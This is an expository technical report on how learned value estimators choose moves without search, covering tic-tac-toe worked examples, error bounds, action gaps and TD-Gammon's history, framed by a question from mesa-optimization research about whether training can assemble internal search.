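# Learned value estimators that act without search

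## What a value estimator is and how it can choose moves

A value estimator, or evaluator, is a learned function that takes a situation and returns a number predicting how well things will go from there. In chess the number is usually the chance of winning, and in a video game it is the score the player can still expect to collect. Most strong chess programs search by trying out sequences of moves on an internal copy of the board, and use an evaluator to score the positions where those sequences end. An evaluator can also guide play without search, and researchers have built agents that work this way since the backgammon programs of the early 1990s.

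How well such agents play bears on whether training can produce a neural network that searches internally when nobody has programmed a search into it. A search needs a world model to predict the situation an action leads to, an evaluator to score that situation, and a selection step to compare the scores and pick an action. Suppose each part is useless without the other two, because a world model alone doesn't rank outcomes, an evaluator alone doesn't affect the choice of action, and a selection step alone has no scores to compare. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that immediately lowers its error. If a part brings no improvement until the others exist, these steps will not build it, and the network may never develop a search. We will call this the assembly argument.

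Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give an early version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They ask whether a network that searches internally is "reachable", meaning that a path of more or less steadily improving networks leads to it. They worry that training may need "a significant portion of the algorithm to be present" before performance starts to rise. But they do not conclude that training cannot reach such a network, because training can cross some dips in performance and they expect varied environments to favour networks that search.

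One way around the problem is to build the search structure by hand. In 2025 Mittal, Kang and Lee described a network with a tree-search algorithm written into it, so that training could adjust the value function and the world model jointly. Each part has the others to work with from the start. Learning to search is harder for a network that starts with none of these parts, but at least one such network seems to have done it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, without being given a model of the game. They found planned moves stored in its internal activations, weights that extend a path square by square (part of a learned world model), negative signals that cut back blocked paths, and a winner-takes-all mechanism that selects among the remaining paths.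 When they erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold the paths, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Training can therefore produce something very like a search, but we can't tell from the finished network what order its parts developed in, or whether each one helped before the others existed.

Real networks may also not divide neatly into these three parts. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, point out that a learned search might work through constraints, such as the threats in a chess position, without ever listing complete solutions. *Searching for Searching for Search* adds that a network with a fixed number of processing steps has to approximate many searches with heuristics. If the parts overlap in this way, the assembly argument is weaker, because more half-built networks might already play slightly better than their neighbours.

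It makes sense to test the evaluator first because it has the best chance of being useful alone. A program can improve its choice of action just by comparing a few scores, whereas a prediction of what happens next doesn't help until something marks one outcome as better than another. The evaluator is also easy to isolate, since an experimenter can switch off a program's search and have it pick moves by score. The assembly argument holds only if the evaluator brings no gain by itself, so even a modest gain would count against it.

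### The definitions, on one small board

Take this position in tic-tac-toe, with X to move:

```
X . O
. O X
. X O
```

Only the top middle, middle left and bottom left squares are free. O threatens to complete a diagonal by taking the bottom left. A win for X counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

The *return* is the total reward from now until the end. In this game, it is just the result. When rewards arrive along the way, the return usually discounts later ones: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. A *policy* is the rule or network that assigns probabilities to actions. Suppose for now that both players pick at random among the free squares.

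The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from s, which is the average of the action values weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The *advantage* A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than that average. Here V(s) = (0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.50, and the other values come from counting O's two possible replies to each move.

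| X plays | O's replies and the result | Q(s,a) | A(s,a) | Value of the new board for O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Middle left: draw. Top middle: X wins | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Middle left | Bottom left: O wins. Top middle: X wins | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top middle | Bottom left: O wins. Middle left: draw | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

These numbers depend on how each side plays as well as on the board. Against an opponent who never makes a mistake, the three action values become 0.5, 0 and 0. If X always takes the bottom left and O still plays at random, V(s) rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

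If X knows only that V(s) = 0.50, X can't tell which square to take. The average of the three action values would still be 0.50 if they were reversed, if they were 1, 0.5 and 0, or if all three were 0.5. A more accurate estimate of V(s) wouldn't help, because it would still be one number for the whole position. To choose a move, the player needs a separate score for each move, and there is more than one way to get them.

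### Four ways for a score to affect play

An agent with action values scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score, written argmax over a of Q(s,a). It needs a list of the available actions, but not the rules for what happens next or a representation of the next position. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess player built this way. Its network takes a position and one candidate move, and returns probabilities over 128 equal bands of win percentage. The mean of that distribution is the move's score. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one takes about 30 runs of the network.

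The action-value network never receives the board that the move produces, so its weights must encode whatever it needs to know about the move's consequences. It therefore has more to learn than a state-value network, but the same games also provide more labels for it. From the same 10 million games, Ruoss and colleagues drew about 530 million state values and 15.3 billion action values, all computed by the chess engine Stockfish 16.

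A state-value estimator can also choose moves if something else generates the positions for it to score. A *ply* is one move by one player, and *one-ply play* means scoring every position reachable in one move and choosing the best. In chess the opponent moves next, so the state-value player of Ruoss and colleagues picks the move whose resulting position is worst for the opponent. On the tic-tac-toe board, X compares the values in the last column, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and picks the lowest, which is again the bottom left. With exact values, the two methods always agree in a game like this one, because each action value is 1 minus the opponent's value of the new board. With learned values they can disagree, because the two networks make different mistakes.

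One-ply play relies on a world model to predict the result of each move. In chess or tic-tac-toe, the rules provide a perfect model. A robot reaching for a cup has no such rules, so it needs a learned model, whose errors add to the evaluator's.

Some lists of actions are too long to score in full. A robot arm can move in endlessly many ways, and a language model can write endlessly many sentences. A policy can instead propose a handful of actions, from which the evaluator picks the best. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes systems in which a learned score ranks behaviour proposed by another component. In the tic-tac-toe position, a player who picks one square at random expects 0.50. A player who draws two squares at random (repeats allowed) and keeps the better one expects about 0.61, and with four draws this rises to about 0.70. The maximum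 is 0.75, but it falls to 0.50 if the policy never proposes the bottom left, however good the evaluator is.

That dependence on proposals can be severe. *IMWM* (2026), a paper on controlling agents from camera images, reports a test in which the planner used the environment's true dynamics instead of its learned predictor, with the same scoring rule and number of tries. It could still miss the actions that reached the goal, because it tried a limited number of action sequences and they were the wrong ones. That planner compares whole sequences of actions, so it is searching, but a player choosing among single sampled actions faces the same limit.

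Finally, an evaluator can be used only to train a policy, which then chooses moves without it. This is the usual role of a *critic*, the value estimator in actor-critic training, where the policy is the *actor*. Suppose X tries the bottom left and wins. The return of 1 is 0.50 higher than the critic's estimate of 0.50, so training makes that move more likely. If the game ends in a draw, the difference is zero and the move's probability doesn't change. Averaged over O's two replies, the difference is +0.25, which is the move's advantage. V(s) could not rank the moves by itself, but it is useful here as a baseline for judging the outcome of the move X tried.

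A policy can also learn from an evaluator by imitation. Ruoss and colleagues trained another network to reproduce the move with the highest Stockfish action value, a method known as behavioural cloning. The network outputs move probabilities but no values, so it reflects Stockfish's evaluations only in how likely it is to choose each move.

### What counts as "no search"

One-ply play looks one move ahead, and some textbooks call it a one-step search, but the literature on chess networks mostly does not. Ruoss and colleagues test AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned from games against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on the same design. They class the "value net only" version of each as performing no additional search and contrast it with a version that runs 400 simulations of *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of positions guided by the network's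 policy and value outputs.

In this report, *search*, or explicit lookahead, means a procedure outside the network that examines sequences of two or more moves before choosing one, so one-ply play does not count as search.

The convention is convenient, but it hides some of the help the evaluator gets. In one-ply play, the programmer supplies a perfect world model, one move deep, and a selection step. A good result therefore shows what an evaluator can do when it is given rudimentary versions of the other two parts. Choosing the move with the highest action value is a cleaner test of the assembly argument, because it uses no world model and only compares values. A person still wrote that comparison, so training did not have to discover it.

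The words "outside the network" matter because a network can also search internally. Hubinger and colleagues define a searching system by its internal structure, not its behaviour. They also suggest that if a DQN agent, a network trained to output action values, could play chess well, it would plausibly have to run something like a tree search inside itself. On that view, strong play with the external search switched off might still come from search inside the network. The Sokoban network, for example, builds and prunes plans internally, though no outside procedure examines its moves.

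The convention also does not cover training. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess player on moves that Stockfish had labelled after searching each one for 50 milliseconds. The player does no search during a game, but it learned from the results of billions of Stockfish searches.

Researchers in this area often measure playing strength with *Elo* ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point, so a 200-point lead gives about 76%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who have faced the same pool of opponents. Ruoss and colleagues therefore warn against comparing ratings from their tournament with ratings from the website Lichess.

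A *probe* is a small model trained to read some quantity from another network's internal activations. If a simple probe can recover action values from a policy, the policy's activations contain information about those values, but this doesn't show that the policy uses it.

### Three things "rewarded" can mean

The word "reward" has at least three meanings, and whether training can reward an evaluator before the rest of a search exists depends on which one is meant.

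In the *prediction* sense, training rewards an evaluator for reducing its prediction error. Suppose an estimator gives 0.40 for the tic-tac-toe position, where returns average 0.50. Raising the estimate reduces the error without any player changing a move. The state-value network of Ruoss and colleagues learned this way. Its loss (the error that training reduces) compares predicted win percentages with Stockfish's, and the rule for choosing moves is applied only after training. In this sense, an evaluator can come before search as long as a designer gives it a target to predict.

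In the *action* sense, training strengthens a score because acting on it brings better results. This can happen only if the score affects the policy's choice of action. Otherwise, improving the score changes no move and so doesn't improve the results. The assembly argument is about this sense, since it concerns an evaluator that no designer asked for, inside a network that learns only from the results of its actions.

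A model can have a score for each move and still often fail to act on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models navigating a five-by-five grid, with only the neighbouring cells visible at each step. They trained linear probes to read the value of each possible move, measured by the remaining distance to the goal on the map revealed so far. In 34% to 58% of the situations tested, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the policy chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

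NicholasKees and janus warn that a probe can pick up something merely correlated with its target, and that the network may not use what the probe finds. Luo and colleagues partly answer the first worry, since their probe still ranked moves correctly when an obstacle forced a detour and counting squares in a straight line gave the wrong order. On the second, they conclude that value information could be read from the network but much of the time did not decide the move.

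In the *training-aid* sense, an evaluator is useful because it helps something else learn. A critic never selects a move, but designers keep it in the system because it helps train the policy. The finished policy need not contain an evaluator. Often, though, the policy and the critic are separate *heads*, or output layers, on a shared network body, so the policy can also use features that the body learns for predicting value. The Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues had this design. Its value training could have given the policy useful features before any of the path-building machinery existed, but examining the finished network cannot settle whether it did.

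## How errors in evaluation become errors in play

The simplest way to act on an evaluator's scores is to be *greedy*, always taking the action with the highest score. How well a greedy player does depends on both the size of the evaluator's errors and where they occur, so an evaluator with larger errors can produce better play than one with smaller errors.

### Greedy play on exact values

The *policy improvement theorem* applies when an evaluator is exactly right about some policy π, even a poor one. It states that a player who always takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) under π does at least as well as π from every situation. In the earlier tic-tac-toe position, this greedy player always takes the bottom left, which raises X's expected result from 0.50 to 0.75.

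To see why the theorem holds, suppose the player takes the greedy action once and then goes back to following π. This can't be worse than following π throughout, because V(s) is an average of the action values and the greedy action has the largest of them. The same is true in the next situation, so the player can be greedy twice before going back, then three times, and so on, without lowering the expected return. In the limit the player is always greedy. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, and add that the greedy policy and π are equally good everywhere only if π was already optimal. So choosing actions by comparing the exact values of any imperfect policy improves play from at least one situation, without search.

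The greedy action is guaranteed to be at least as good as following π only if the action values are exact. If each value can be off by e, the greedy action may be up to 2e worse than following π, since one estimate can be too high by e while another is too low by e. A half-trained evaluator can therefore make a policy worse. Departing from π only when the estimated gain exceeds 2e restores the guarantee but misses smaller improvements.

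### A bound on the loss

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, work out how much approximate values can cost. They write V* for the *optimal value*, the expected return under the best possible policy, and suppose that an estimate lies within e of V* in every situation. The player knows the rewards and the chances of each next situation, and picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of what follows. Compared with optimal play, this player loses at most

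2γe / (1 − γ).

To prove the bound, let L be the largest loss from any situation, and consider the situation where it occurs. The greedy action looks at least as good as the optimal one there, and the estimates of what follows are off by at most e in either direction, so choosing it loses at most 2γe if play is optimal afterwards. Later greedy choices add a further loss of at most L, discounted by γ because it comes one step later. So L ≤ 2γe + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

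With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the bound is 2 × 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.9. On a scale from 0 to 1 this is almost useless, since it guarantees only 0.1 to a player who could have had 1. For a player who uses estimated action values, Singh and Yee's bound is 2e/(1 − γ), which equals 1 here and guarantees nothing.

The worst case can happen, so a better proof could not tighten the bound. Suppose a player in a room can leave for a reward of 0, which ends the game, or stay for a reward of −0.09 per step. The discount factor is 0.9, and the optimal value is 0 both inside and outside the room. If the estimator gives +0.05 for the room and −0.05 for outside, leaving scores 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.045, and staying scores −0.09 + 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.045. A player that breaks the tie by staying will repeat this small mistake at every step, for a total discounted reward of −0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = −0.9.

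At γ = 1 the inequality in the proof becomes L ≤ 2e + L, which is true for any L, so the bound gives no information. This matters for chess and backgammon, where programs usually predict the undiscounted result of the game. Mastin and Jaillet, in work on loss bounds for decision problems, point to separate results for undiscounted problems of fixed length. The reasoning above also gives a simple bound, since a player who makes N moves loses at most 2e on each, or 2eN in total. With e = 0.05, this bound becomes uninformative after ten moves.

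A smaller γ makes the bound smaller, but Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted return does not necessarily mean that the player came close to succeeding. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 30 steps away. At γ = 0.9, the goal is worth about 0.04 from the start, so a player who never reaches it loses only that much.

### How depth shrinks the error

A player who looks h steps ahead compares plans of h actions, counts the rewards along the way, scores the situation at the end with the evaluator, and takes the first action of the best plan. Efroni and colleagues show that this amounts to one-step greedy play with a better evaluator. To build that evaluator, replace every score with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next score, and repeat this h − 1 times. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, because it pushes the original estimates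 one step further into the future. The new evaluator is within γ^(h−1)·e of V*, and putting this into Singh and Yee's bound gives

2γ^h·e / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the bound is 0.9^h. It falls from 0.90 at one step to 0.59 at five, 0.35 at ten and 0.12 at twenty. A player without search has only the one-step bound of 0.90, the weakest of these guarantees.

At γ = 1 the multiplier is 1, so extra depth does not improve the worst case until the search starts reaching the end of the game. Depth can still help while values are being learned. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) studies an algorithm that learns values while planning h steps ahead in an undiscounted task of H steps. If each value update adds an error of up to ε, the algorithm's eventual loss is at most 2Hε/h. It stores values only at every h-th step, so a larger h leaves fewer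 places for errors to build up.

All of this assumes a perfect world model. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), a paper on planning with learned models, gives a bound that includes both the evaluator's error and the model's error. As lookahead depth increases, the evaluator's term shrinks and the model's term grows, so an agent with a good evaluator and a poor model may do better with a short lookahead.

### Why play is often better than the bound

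Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that agents often play almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. His example is a random walk along a chain of 500 states. After k rounds of computation, the error shrinks in proportion to γ^k, but the loss in performance shrinks roughly in proportion to γ^(1.85k), so when the error has fallen tenfold, the loss has fallen about seventyfold.

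One reason is that a greedy player uses only the order of the scores. Consider two estimators scoring the same three moves:

| Move | True value | Precise estimator | Rough estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Average error | | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Move chosen | | B | A |

The rough estimator's average error is about eight times larger, but it leads the player to the best move, while the precise one leads to a move worth 0.05 less. The rough estimates are all too low by nearly the same amount, and an error that all moves share cancels when the player compares them. The precise estimates are off in opposite directions for A and B, which is enough to reverse their order. Chess positions one move apart have most of their pieces in the same places, so an evaluator probably makes many of the same errors about all of them. Average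 error is therefore a poor guide to play. Rank correlation, which researchers have measured for chess evaluators, is a better one. A critic that predicts returns fairly well can still rank individual steps little better than chance.

The *action gap* is the difference in true value between the best and second-best action, here 0.05. If every error is smaller than half the gap, the best action still gets the highest score, so more accuracy would not change the choice in that situation. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) describes how, with γ below 1 and finitely many situations and actions, a long enough lookahead gives optimal play however bad the evaluator is. The same condition explains this, because a longer lookahead discounts the evaluator's error more, until it is smaller than half the smallest gap.

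When the gap is small, mistakes are likelier but also cheaper, as *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out. Farahmand turns this trade-off into a theorem for problems with two actions. Suppose that, among the situations optimal play visits, the share with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ. If the action values are within e of the optimal ones, the average loss is at most

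2^(1+ζ) · c · C · e^(1+ζ).

C measures how far other policies can stray from the situations that optimal play visits, and is never below 1/(1 − γ). A larger ζ means that near-ties are rarer. For example, let ζ = 1, c = 1, γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, and let C have its smallest possible value, 10. A wrong choice is possible only where the gap is at most 0.1, which is true of at most a tenth of situations, and it loses at most 0.1. The average loss is therefore at most 0.01 per step, and multiplying by C gives a bound of 0.1, compared with 1 from Singh and Yee's bound for action values.

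Under perfect play, every chess position is worth exactly 0, 0.5 or 1, so two moves either have the same value or differ by at least 0.5. An evaluator that was always within 0.24 of these values would never throw away a win or a draw, even though the bound gives no guarantee at γ = 1. But nobody has such an evaluator for chess. The win percentages that Ruoss and colleagues used as targets vary continuously, so the gaps between moves can be tiny.

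If gaps between action scores matter this much, widening them on purpose might improve play. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) changed DQN's training rule to lower each action's target in proportion to how far its score lies below the best one. They prove that, with exact representation, an optimal action still has the highest score. The scores of the other actions no longer predict their returns accurately, but across 60 Atari games, the new rule did significantly better than the old one on 37 and worse on one.

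The size of the action gap is probably not the whole explanation. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether agents trained with a low γ perform poorly because their action gaps are small, either absolutely or relative to the values themselves. It rejected both hypotheses and instead attributed the poor performance to large differences in gap size between situations. This finding concerns how networks learn, however, and doesn't change how gap size matters when an agent acts on scores it has already learned.

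The action gap helps less when actions vary continuously, because some other action is always almost as good as the best one. Bertsekas has a different explanation that covers this case. He shows that one-step greedy play is equivalent to one step of Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by successive approximation, applied to the equation that defines V*. Near the solution, the smaller the error is, the smaller the fraction of it that remains after a Newton step.

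A small control problem shows that a large evaluation error can have little effect on play. A player at distance x from a target chooses a move u, incurs a penalty of x² + u², and ends up at x + u. With no discounting, the lowest possible total penalty is about 1.618x². Suppose the evaluator predicts 2x², which is 24% too high. Greedy play then moves two thirds of the way to the target at each step and incurs 1.625x² in total, only 0.4% more than the optimum. But a bad enough evaluator still ruins play. If it predicts a future penalty of zero everywhere, the greedy player never moves and incurs x² at every step forever.

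### Long games and overestimated moves

In Farahmand's proof, the total loss is the sum of the value each choice gives up, discounted if rewards are discounted, over the situations the greedy player reaches. Small error rates therefore add up in a long game. A player who turns a draw into a loss on one move in a hundred will lose about a third of 40-move games against a perfect opponent, since 1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33. Halving the error rate reduces this to about 18%. Real opponents also make mistakes, so a player who keeps making occasional errors can still win often.

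The errors may also get worse as the game goes on, because a mistake can lead to situations that good players rarely reach, where the evaluator may have had little training. The factor C in Farahmand's theorem accounts for this, but C becomes infinite if some policy can reach situations that optimal play never visits, and then the theorem guarantees nothing.

Greedy choice also favours moves whose scores are too high. Suppose three moves are all worth 0.50, and each estimate is independently 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.575, because it is 0.60 unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. Bellemare and colleagues note that this bias is strongest when the action values are close together.

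The bias does no harm to play when the moves are equally good, but it can when they differ. Suppose one move is worth 0.55 and the evaluator scores it exactly, while each alternative is worth 0.45 and is scored 0.60 or 0.30 with equal probability. With one alternative, the greedy player picks wrongly half the time. With five, it picks wrongly 97% of the time, because it errs if even one of them is overrated. A policy that proposes more candidate moves therefore gives a noisy evaluator more chances to overrate a worse move. The gains from extra candidates in the tic-tac-toe example depended on exact scores.

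The same bias can enter during training. DQN learns each action value from the immediate reward plus the discounted *highest* score in the next situation, so overestimating that score raises the target for the action that led there. In one game of Space Invaders, Bellemare and colleagues found that their gap-widening rules gave lower and more realistic value estimates than DQN's usual rule. They suspect that wider gaps reduce the bias. If so, some of the improvement in their Atari scores came from less overestimation.

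## TD-Gammon: backgammon played from a learned evaluation

TD-Gammon is a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. Its first version chose every move by one-ply play, relying only on its learned evaluator. The error bounds above give no guarantee of how well such a program will play, and TD-Gammon's estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more. Even so, it lost to some of the best players in the world by only about a quarter of a point per game.

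In backgammon, two players each move fifteen checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 spaces, by the numbers they roll on the dice. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker *hits* it and sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a space block the opponent from landing there. The first player to take all fifteen checkers off the board wins one point, or two points (a *gammon*) if the opponent has taken none off. A position's *equity* is the number of points a player can expect to win from it.

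### The training loop

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, encoded the board as 198 numbers. Four numbers for each space and colour record how many checkers of that colour are there, and the other six cover the checkers hit, the checkers taken off and whose turn it is. These inputs feed a layer of up to 40 hidden units, and the outputs estimate each side's chances of a win or a gammon.

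After each roll, the program lists the legal moves, about 20 on average, and runs the network on every resulting board. It then plays the move with the highest equity for the side to move. The same network plays both sides. Its weights start out random, so the first games are nearly random and can last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 to 60.

The network learns from the difference between successive predictions. If Y_t is its estimate for the position at step t, the algorithm, called TD(λ), changes the weights w by

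Δw = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) · Σ_{k=1..t} λ^(t−k) ∇_w Y_k.

Here α is the learning rate, which Tesauro set to 0.1, and the gradient ∇_w Y_k shows how to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k. Suppose White's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a lucky roll. The error of 0.10 raises the estimates for earlier positions. With Tesauro's λ of 0.7, the update applies at full strength to the position just before the roll, at 0.7 of that strength to the position before it, at 0.49 to the one before that, and so on. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}, so the network learns from real outcomes as well as its own estimates. Setting λ to 1 would train every position towards the final result, and setting it to 0 would train each position only towards the next estimate.

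The formula rewards only accurate prediction. Better predictions improve play only because Tesauro used the estimates to choose moves. No theorem guaranteed that this combination would work, and he warned that the program could settle on a poor strategy that looked consistent when it played against itself.

### What it learned, and when

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that in the first few thousand games the networks learned basic tactics such as hitting the opponent, not leaving lone checkers exposed, and holding spaces with two or more checkers. A linear function of the board can express all of these, since each is a fixed bonus or penalty for a feature, whatever else is on the board. That linear function already played better than a typical human beginner.

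Subtler ideas took several tens of thousands of games to learn, such as that a space worth holding early on, because it blocks the opponent, becomes a liability once the player's other checkers have passed it. Acting on even a crude version of the evaluator produced far better play than random moves, and refinements improved it further.

The best network without built-in backgammon knowledge had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation. It won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial-grade program from Sun Microsystems. The untrained networks won about 1%, and Tesauro estimates that human beginners would win 40% and experts 75%. A network of the same design trained on a large collection of a human expert's moves won 59.4%. Boyan (1992) independently implemented the method and confirmed the results.

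Tesauro also gave the versions that challenged champions hand-designed inputs from Neurogammon, his earlier program, including the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit. The probability of being hit is a small piece of lookahead, since it depends on what the opponent could roll next. A hand-written routine computed it, so even without search, TD-Gammon received some information about the next move that it did not have to learn.

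In 1991, version 1.0 played 51 games against three leading players, including the former world champions Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel, and lost by 13 points. Version 2.0 lost by 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games. These matches are too short to rank the versions. A single game's result varies by about a point or more, so an average over 40 games is uncertain by roughly 0.15 to 0.2 points, and the doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes, adds to this uncertainty. Version 2.0 also combined more training with a two-ply search, so the match results don't show how much each change helped.

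Tesauro attributes such good play from inaccurate estimates to the cancelling of shared errors described earlier. He had found the opposite problem in a simple endgame, where exact values are available from a table. The network's predictions kept getting more accurate with training, but its choice of moves peaked after some tens of thousands of games and then got worse. He suggests this may have happened because the test positions differed from those in training, or because minimising prediction error is a different goal from choosing good moves.

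### What search added

For each possible move, a two-ply search in backgammon finds the opponent's best reply with each of the 21 distinct rolls and averages the results. With about 20 moves per roll, a full two-ply search scores roughly 8,400 positions, compared with 20 for one-ply play.

Tesauro and Galperin (2025) measured the gain from search most cleanly in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a paper written in the mid-1990s that appeared online much later. They graded players by the average equity lost per move on about 800 test positions. TD-Gammon 2.1 lost 0.0120 points per move at one ply and 0.00843 at two, so searching to two ply cut the loss by about 30%.

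They also tried *rollouts*, which continue the game from each candidate move many times with random dice, using the evaluator to choose both sides' moves, and average the outcomes. Rollouts ran to the end of the game for the faster players, but for the slower networks they stopped after 7 or 11 steps and used the evaluator's score for the position reached.

| Player | Loss per move without search | Loss per move with rollouts |
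|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Linear network, raw board only | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
| TD-trained network, 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.0032 to 0.0043 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, 80 hidden units | 0.0120 | 0.0018 to 0.0027 |

Tesauro and Galperin estimate that the best humans would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move. At about 25 decisions per game, TD-Gammon without search would then trail them by 0.15 to 0.18 points per game, a little less than the 0.2 to 0.25 that Robertie estimated for version 1.0. With rollouts, it would lead them. The bottom right figure should be treated with some caution because TD-Gammon's own rollouts supplied the grades.

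Search matters here, since it removes up to 85% of TD-Gammon's remaining error, but the evaluator had already removed 96% of the random player's loss. The top row bears on the assembly argument because it shows that, in backgammon at least, the evaluator is the more useful part to have first. Rollouts with random moves amount to a search with a perfect world model and no learned evaluator, and they lose more than three times as much per move as a simple linear evaluator with no search.

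The gain from a second ply may vary between programs. In *TDLeaf(λ)*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver tested LGammon, a program modelled on TD-Gammon. Two-ply search changed its move in 24% of positions and won it an extra 0.25 points per game. They then trained the network for 50,000 more games using two-ply search, but its two-ply play did not improve. The evaluator trained without search was already about as good for searching as they could make it. A designer, or perhaps a training process, could therefore add search to such an evaluator later without rebuilding it.

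Kit Woolsey, then one of the top-ranked players, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games and considered it better than humans in complex positions that call for judgment. It was weaker in technical positions, where a human can calculate the right play. Tesauro expected a three-ply search to remove many of its technical errors. Later versions searched three plies, and Baxter and colleagues describe the improvement as significant but give no figure.

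### Was temporal-difference learning necessary?

Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, doubted that TD(λ) explained the program's success. They set all 3,980 weights of a similar network to zero and trained it by *hill-climbing*. At each step they added random noise to the current champion's weights to create a challenger, and the two played a few games. If the challenger won enough of them (three out of four at first, later seven out of eight), they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Each pair of games used the same dice with the sides swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

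The network initially lost every game against Pubeval, a benchmark program that Tesauro had trained on expert moves. After 100,000 rounds it won 40%, and the best run reached 45%. Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning was "non-essential" and that the success came from self-play combined with the nature of backgammon. A backgammon game stays uncertain until late, because one roll can reverse it. They argue that this keeps a program that plays itself from settling into mediocre play, as often happens in games without dice.

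In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, his reply to Pollack and Blair, Tesauro (1998) ran his 1992 networks against Pubeval. Those with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units won 50.7%, 55.7% and 60.2% of games, respectively. The 20-unit network is almost the same as Pollack and Blair's, but he estimates that it is 400 to 550 rating points stronger, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. He suspects that their hill-climbing learned only a linear function, because their networks could not match Pubeval, which is itself linear. When he repeated their experiment, the weights stayed so small that the hidden units had almost no nonlinear effect.

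Tesauro is right that the two methods did not reach similar levels, so "non-essential" is too strong. But the hill-climbing experiment is more informative for the assembly argument because, unlike TD(λ), hill-climbing gives the evaluator no prediction target. A change to the scores was kept only if acting on the new scores won games, which is the "action" sense of reward described earlier. Through this selection alone, an evaluator that began by scoring every position the same became a competent player. Pollack and Blair supplied the list of legal moves and the rule for choosing among them, so the experiment does not show whether training could have produced those as well.

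### Why chess is harder

Researchers soon tried the same approach on chess, Othello and Go, with less success. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000) argue in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* that tactics make it far harder in these games for a small network to rank moves at one ply with near-human skill.

A simple chess evaluator counts material, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 12, the values the chess program KnightCap started with. If the queen can capture a defended pawn, the board after the capture scores one pawn better, so a one-ply player takes it. The opponent then takes the queen, and the player is 11 down. A two-ply search finds the recapture. To avoid the mistake without search, the evaluator would have to determine from the board alone which pieces are attacked, which are defended and who comes out ahead in each exchange. Longer combinations make this much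 harder.

Threats in backgammon are milder than in chess. A checker one space behind an opponent's lone checker needs a 1 to hit it directly, which comes up on 11 of the 36 rolls. The evaluator can average the danger over the possible rolls, and small changes to the board usually change that average only a little. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss. Tesauro expected this to make chess values harder to learn. He also expected a linear function of the raw board to play chess very badly, because a piece's value depends so much on where the other pieces are. If so, a chess evaluator would not make the easy early gains that TD-Gammon made.

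Dice help with training too. They force a program that plays itself into a wide range of positions, whereas two copies of a deterministic chess program tend to repeat similar games. Dice also limit how far ahead opponents can search. With 21 possible rolls and about 20 moves for each, every extra ply multiplies the positions to consider by several hundred. *A Parallel Network that Learns Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1989) therefore describes backgammon as a game in which judgment matters more than lookahead. Baxter and colleagues say that humans probably can't search deeply in backgammon either. If they are right, TD-Gammon's results against champions partly compare it with other players who hardly search.

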